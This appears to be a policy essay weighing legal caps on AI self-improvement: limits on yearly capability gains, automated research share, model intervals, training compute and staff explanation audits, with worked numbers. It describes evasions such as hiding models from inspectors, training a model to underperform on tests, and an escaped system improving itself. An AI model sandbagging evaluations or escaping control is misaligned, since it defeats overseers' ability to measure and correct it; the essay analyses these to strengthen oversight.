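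A speed limit on AI progress can be clear if it contains a number, but it does badly on the other tests. Nobody would find 16 points of progress a year obviously intolerable and 14 points fine, and the right number will change as defences improve. Road speed limits have the same defects and still save lives. A limit on AI progress is probably best understood as a similar regulation, which a treaty could include alongside a red line on unapproved self-improvement.

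### A cap on capability gains

The most direct approach is to limit how much better a developer's models may become.

> *No developer may raise the score of its best AI system on the Epoch Capabilities Index by more than 15 points in any period of twelve months. The limit covers systems that never leave the company, and no approval creates an exception.*

The current pace is about 15 points a year. A developer that started with its full allowance and moved five times as fast would have to stop after 365 × 15/75 = 73 days.

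| Pace | Days until the developer must stop | Days it must then wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 365 | 0 |
| 1.9 times as fast | 192 | 173 |
| 5 times as fast | 73 | 292 |
| 10 times as fast | 37 | 328 |

A developer that had already gained 15 points over the past year would have used up its allowance, so it couldn't speed up at all. The limit would apply to "any period of twelve months" because a developer could otherwise gain 15 points in the last 73 days of one calendar year and 15 more in the first 73 days of the next. The clause would also need an exemption for companies that are catching up, because a start-up's first good model might gain far more than 15 points over its previous one.

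Measurement error makes the stopping point less exact, so legislators would have to decide whether an inspector must prove a breach or the developer must prove compliance. Claude Fable 5's score is uncertain by about 3.25 points in either direction. If two scores have independent errors of that size, the difference between them is uncertain by √(3.25² + 3.25²) = 4.6 points. An inspector who wanted to be about 95 per cent sure of a breach would have to wait for a measured gain of 19.6 points, which would give a developer at five times today's pace another 22 days. If the developer had to prove compliance, it would have to stop at 10.4 points, which it would reach in about eight months at today's pace.

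A developer could meet the cap by keeping its best model away from the inspectors. This would be a serious gap because, as thezvi notes, one could still argue from public models alone that Anthropic's progress has not sped up much. The evidence became stronger when METR included unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a technical report on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the speedup at 1.7 times, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it had data on newer models.

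A developer could also train a model to do badly on the index's tests, or improve abilities the tests don't measure, such as choosing good experiments. Inspectors could catch some of this by running secret tests and watching how the developer's own staff use the model.

Deciding what the developer must stop doing is harder. Suppose it stopped training larger models for 292 days but let its agents keep looking for better algorithms at five times today's pace. They might find improvements worth 60 points. The developer would have obeyed the cap, but a very large jump could follow if someone stole the algorithms or the law changed. In practice the improvements would probably be worth less than 60 points, because the agents couldn't test their ideas at full scale or get help from a better model. The cap would still give governments and hospitals more time, because they only have to cope with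 models that have been built.

### A cap on the automated share of research

A limit on automation would keep people in the work and might slow it down as well.

> *AI systems may lead no more than 25 per cent of a developer's AI research and development in any quarter, measured by the time the work would take people.*

"Lead" means the same here as on Anthropic's scale. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research in August, so Anthropic would already be slightly over the limit.

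The cap looks as if it would limit speed too. If agents finished their quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would go only 1.33 times as fast. But AI also helps people with the work they lead. If agents lead a share *s* and finish it instantly, and people with AI assistance work *m* times as fast as before, research goes

*m* / (1 − *s*)

times as fast. With *s* = 0.25 and *m* = 4, that is 5.3 times. A company could therefore pass a fivefold speedup without breaking the cap. Anthropic's experience points the same way, because its staff told METR that AI assistance accounted for more of the speedup than fully autonomous work did.

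Developers could also lower the share of tasks that agents lead without changing the research much. If agents led 500 of 1,000 equal tasks, a company could bring their share down to 25 per cent by giving people 1,000 trivial tasks. Or it could divide each request into smaller ones and have an employee press a button between them, so that the AI would be counted as "collaborating" instead of "leading".

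Regulators don't yet have the data to notice this. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting of how much of companies' research is automated or how much computing power they give to experiments that AI directs. Asking employees wouldn't settle these questions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. In informal polls in October, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, and METR considered those answers very weak evidence too.

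The cap would also restrict work that few people object to. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, people use a technology to make better versions of it, as Iron Age smiths used iron to make more and stronger iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and builds its successor by itself. The author supports laws to keep people in control of AI development but thinks the risks of weak recursion don't justify a ban.

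The author adds that safety work at every leading company depends on AI, and that research on alignment and interpretability can also make models more capable. An exemption for safety work would therefore be easy to abuse.

The objection is weaker against a cap on capability gains, which lets developers use AI however they like until their models improve too much. The author accepts that weak recursion could soon bring faster progress than anyone has yet seen and make the best systems considerably more dangerous. That is a good reason to cap capability gains, even for someone who doesn't want to restrict how developers use AI.

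### A minimum interval between generations

A government could instead require developers to wait between models.

> *A developer may not finish training a frontier model within 180 days of finishing the previous one.*

The clause would have changed Anthropic's schedule in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models. One had finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The clause would have allowed one of them, while Anthropic's own 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research would probably have allowed all three.

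A required interval between new models weakens the feedback loop because each model has to exist before it can help build the next. If every new model made research 20 per cent faster, a company that built a new model each month would work 1.2<sup>12</sup> = 8.9 times as fast after a year. With two models a year, it would work only 1.2<sup>2</sup> = 1.44 times as fast. The real difference would be smaller, since a model that took six months would usually be a bigger improvement than one that took a month.

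But the clause doesn't limit the size of each step. A company whose research moved at 75 points a year could comply by releasing a new model every 180 days, each 37 points better than the last. Governments would have half a year between models but would spend much of it preparing for abilities they had never seen. Several smaller steps might be safer, because people could learn from each one.

Developers could also evade a required interval between models by continuing to train the same model and calling each improvement an update, or by setting up two subsidiaries that took turns and produced a model every 90 days. The law could treat affiliated companies as one developer and define a new model as any system that scores 3 points more than the last, but that definition would be hard to apply because 3 points is less than the measurement error. An interval would therefore work best alongside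 a cap on gains, with the interval giving people time to examine each model and the cap limiting how different the next one could be.

### A compute limit

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge intelligence, which makes computing power an attractive thing to limit.

> *No developer may use more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train an AI system.*

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the number here is only an example. Whatever number the drafters chose, the limit would loosen over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a fixed limit *L* allows as much as

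*L* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

would have allowed at the start. Estimates of *g* vary a great deal. The table uses those that Cunningham and colleagues cite, along with both ends of Epoch AI's interval.

| Estimate | Growth each year | Value of the limit after three years | Time until it is worth ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on small models | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 5.7 years |
| Epoch AI, slow end | 1.8 times | 5.7 times | 4.0 years |
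| Research on the largest models | 2.5 times | 16 times | 2.5 years |
| Cunningham and colleagues' main figure | 3 times | 27 times | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, fast end | 6.3 times | 256 times | 1.2 years |
| Highest figure they cite | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1 year |

A regulator who believed Epoch AI's main figure would have to lower the limit from 10<sup>27</sup> to 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations over three years to keep it equally strict. At the slow end of Epoch AI's interval, the limit would have to fall to 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and at the fast end to 3.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. These two limits differ by a factor of 45, so a regulator who lowered the limit on a fixed schedule could easily make it far too strict or far too loose.

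A fixed limit on training compute would still slow AI down at first. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so a threefold improvement each year would add about 7 points a year, roughly half the current pace. But if automated researchers found better algorithms five times as fast, efficiency would grow 3<sup>5</sup> = 243-fold a year, which would add about 36 points a year with no increase in training compute. A compute limit would therefore be least effective against the automated research that a ban on self-improvement is meant to control, unless the limit also made better algorithms harder to discover.

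A limit on training runs alone would probably not limit speed. METR is confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. *Iron Makes Iron* points out that agents also need computing power to write software, design experiments and produce training data, and that every leading company has greatly increased its supply since METR's baseline period. Drafters could instead limit the total computing power a company devotes to AI research, but inspectors would then have to distinguish an agent doing research from the same model answering customers, perhaps on the same chips.

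A developer below the limit could also run its model for longer on each answer, or train several specialised models and have them work together. A compute limit could still be a useful backstop, because large data centres are hard to hide and a limit can apply before anyone has built the dangerous system.

### A condition that staff can explain the changes

The last device limits speed indirectly, through the time people need to understand the work.

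> *No AI system may take part in AI research until the developer's staff have explained to independent examiners, without help from AI, what changed since the previous system and why.*

Suppose a new model differs from the last in 1,000 ways, and a skilled employee needs two working days to understand each change. A hundred employees would need four weeks, which would limit the company to 13 models a year. Four hundred would need one week, which would raise the limit to 52. A rich company could therefore go faster by hiring more employees, at least until it ran out of suitable people.

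A company could also simplify its explanation. "We let agents adjust the training data" could truthfully describe 10,000 changes. Examiners would have to decide how much detail to demand, and choose changes at random so that staff couldn't memorise an explanation written by an AI. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose are meant to do this, but no leading company has tried one.

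Staff might explain every change honestly and still not understand the model they had built. In *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, Kumari (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki describes modern AI as largely grown rather than designed in the traditional sense. Researchers may understand individual components without being able to explain how the whole system behaves. Requiring staff to explain each change would therefore help against sabotage and careless changes, but the finished model would still need testing.

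### Forbidding what is unapproved or too fast

None of these devices works well against both dangers. A prohibition could combine the approval qualifier with a cap on gains, so that a developer would break it either by proceeding without approval or by exceeding the cap.

> *No AI system may improve itself, or build a system of similar or greater ability, without the explicit approval of the national authority. Whether or not the authority approves, no developer may raise the score of its best system by more than 15 points in any period of twelve months.*

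The table applies each rule to five hypothetical cases. The escaped system gains 3 points a year. The fast laboratory gains 75 points a year, and its agents lead most of the research. The slow laboratory gains 5 points a year with a modest training run, and its agents lead 30 per cent of the work. The human researchers find a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computing power, which raises their gain for the year above 15 points. In routine tuning, a program tries thousands of settings overnight and keeps the ones that score best.

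| Rule | Escaped system, slow gains | Approved laboratory, five times the usual pace | Approved laboratory, slow gains | Fast leap by human researchers | Routine automated tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval qualifier | Prohibited | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted once approved |
| Cap on gains | Permitted | Prohibited after 73 days at the latest | Permitted | Prohibited | Permitted |
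| Cap on automated share | Permitted | Prohibited | Prohibited | Permitted | Permitted |
| Minimum interval | Permitted | Permitted, in larger steps | Permitted | Permitted | Doubtful |
| Compute limit | Permitted | Permitted if the gains come from algorithms | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Staff explanation | Prohibited | Permitted with enough staff | Permitted | Permitted | Doubtful |
| Unapproved or too fast | Prohibited | Prohibited after 73 days at the latest | Permitted | Prohibited | Permitted once approved |

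The combined clause forbids the escape and the fast laboratory but allows the slow laboratory. OpenAI could still build an automated researcher but could not use it to speed up research much beyond today's pace. If the company's plans for 2028 depend on a large acceleration, it would have to change them.

A prohibition obviously won't persuade an escaped system to stop, but it would oblige developers to prevent the escape.

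A cap on the speed of AI progress would also restrict human researchers. This is harder to defend than restricting automated research, but the public needs time to adapt to a sudden leap in capability whether humans or AI produced it. A company could still use its researchers' discoveries under a cap. For example, if they found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the company could build an ordinary new model far more cheaply, then release the larger gains over several years.

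Routine tuning raises the question of what counts as self-improvement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. One test, based on the definition in the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, is whether the improved system makes further improvements.

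A program that tunes a model's settings usually doesn't become better at tuning, so it would fail this test. If the tuned model then designed the next round of tuning, the process might pass. An authority could give standing approval for ordinary tuning and require a separate decision once the tuned model helped design it.

The institute expects recursive self-improvement to develop gradually, so there may be no clear day when a company starts to need a new kind of approval. A company that benefits from waiting would probably notice the change late. The speed part of the combined clause avoids this problem because it counts points regardless of how a developer gained them.

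### Would regulators notice in time?

A thorough investigation can take months. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their findings on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July, 113 days earlier, had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer at five times today's pace would gain 23 points in those 113 days and pass the annual cap before anyone had reported a problem.

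The developer's own reports may not fill the gap. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration under way. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so the delay probably did little harm in this case.

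Enforcing a cap should take less time than METR's investigation did, because inspectors could check a fixed cap of 15 points without a historical baseline or an explanation of what caused the change. METR had to compare Anthropic's progress with its past and work out how much of the change was due to AI, which it put at perhaps 80 per cent. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a secondary account, reports that the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on METR's method, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. To enforce the cap, an inspector inside the company could test each model during training and again when training ended.

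Test results would still take time, but the law could allow for the delay. If results took 30 days, a developer at five times today's pace would gain about 6 points while it waited, so the law could order it to pause at 9 points instead of 15. It would be unfair to pause a developer at today's pace when it reached 9 points after about seven months, so it would be better to apply the earlier stopping point only to developers that had gained more than, say, 7.5 points in the past three months.

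Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to brake later. He used to lead safety work at the US government's AI testing body and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he speaks only for himself. Critics might still prefer to wait until the danger is clearer. His argument against waiting is strongest for inspection and testing, which take time to set up and are a fairly small burden if the danger never comes. It is weaker for a strict cap, which is a larger burden.

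### What happens when benchmarks run out?

An index based on tests that models have already mastered can't detect further improvement. If one model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 99, the difference might be luck, even if the successor is far better at harder work. Progress would seem to slow down and the cap would stop working just as models became most capable.

Epoch AI can add harder tests, but its earlier scores may then shift by a few points. That is acceptable for research, but it might put a company that had gained 14 points over a legal limit of 15. The law could avoid this by requiring inspectors to test the old and new models together on the same tests and calculate the gain only from those results. Developers would have to keep their old models for at least a year.

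METR warns that Anthropic's version of the index might also exaggerate real improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. For both reasons, a regulator would be wise to use several measures, including the length of tasks AI can complete and how much the developer's own research has sped up. A developer could probably get around one measure, but making fast progress look slow on all of them would be much harder.

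### What would a cap cost?

If AI could advance at 75 points a year, a cap would hold back useful abilities as well as dangerous ones. Fist and Khan warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slowing down should not be taken lightly, because advances in AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour.

If AI progress were capped at today's pace, people would still get the progress they currently expect and would miss only the acceleration. Hospitals and businesses could also still make better use of existing models. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, develop this idea with several colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They suggest that if pacing becomes necessary, governments should first set thresholds for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources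 from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

That would waste less than a complete halt, and it would give researchers something useful to do during the 292 days in the example. It would also need close supervision, because work on making automation safer can also make it more capable. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and they mainly recommend preparations that would be worthwhile even if the danger proved small.

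A cap of 15 points a year could be too low. Pachocki's principle, as Kumari reports it, is that AI should develop as fast as confidence in safety allows, which might be more than 15 points in a good year and none in a bad one. This makes more sense than a permanent number, but confidence is harder to measure than capability, and developers have an incentive to be confident. A law could start at 15 points and let an independent authority raise or lower the cap once it had published evidence for the change. Developers would then have a reason to invest in safety research, since good results would let them go faster.

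### What if some countries stay outside?

A cap would be dangerous for the countries that obeyed it if others could overtake them. Suppose the leading developers are 7.5 points ahead of a country outside the agreement and advance at 15 points a year. The outsider would catch up in six months if it advanced at 30 points a year, and in 46 days if it advanced at 75. The agreement would then have slowed the more careful developers and let someone else take the lead.

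The outsider might not be able to move that fast. It would need many chips, which members of the agreement could refuse to sell. It might also have been learning from the leaders' models, which would now improve more slowly. Fist and colleagues also want the United States to extend its lead over China, to gain time and more influence in negotiations. In the example, a lead of 15 points instead of 7.5 would double the time available. But a rival might see a growing lead as a reason to race, and refuse to join an agreement that would keep it behind.

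The treaty could include a release clause letting members raise the cap if an outsider's best model came within 5 points of theirs. Governments might be more willing to sign if they knew they could raise the cap in that case. The clause would also give developers a reason to exaggerate a rival's progress, so an independent body would have to measure the gap. That body might have little access to the rival's internal models.

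Enforcement among the members would also be difficult. One employee of a leading company told Field and colleagues that it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following such rules, and others thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. This objection is serious for a cap on the automated share, which inspectors could check only by watching how researchers work, but less serious for a compute limit, because governments can track chip sales and look for large data centres from outside.

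Countries that didn't trust one another could therefore start with a compute limit and lower it as algorithms improved. Each could enforce a cap on capability gains at home, where its inspectors had access to the models, and share the results with the others as they developed better ways to verify them. Until then, a suspicious government could check only the compute limit for itself, so the limit would need to be strict enough to account for algorithms that the government couldn't see.
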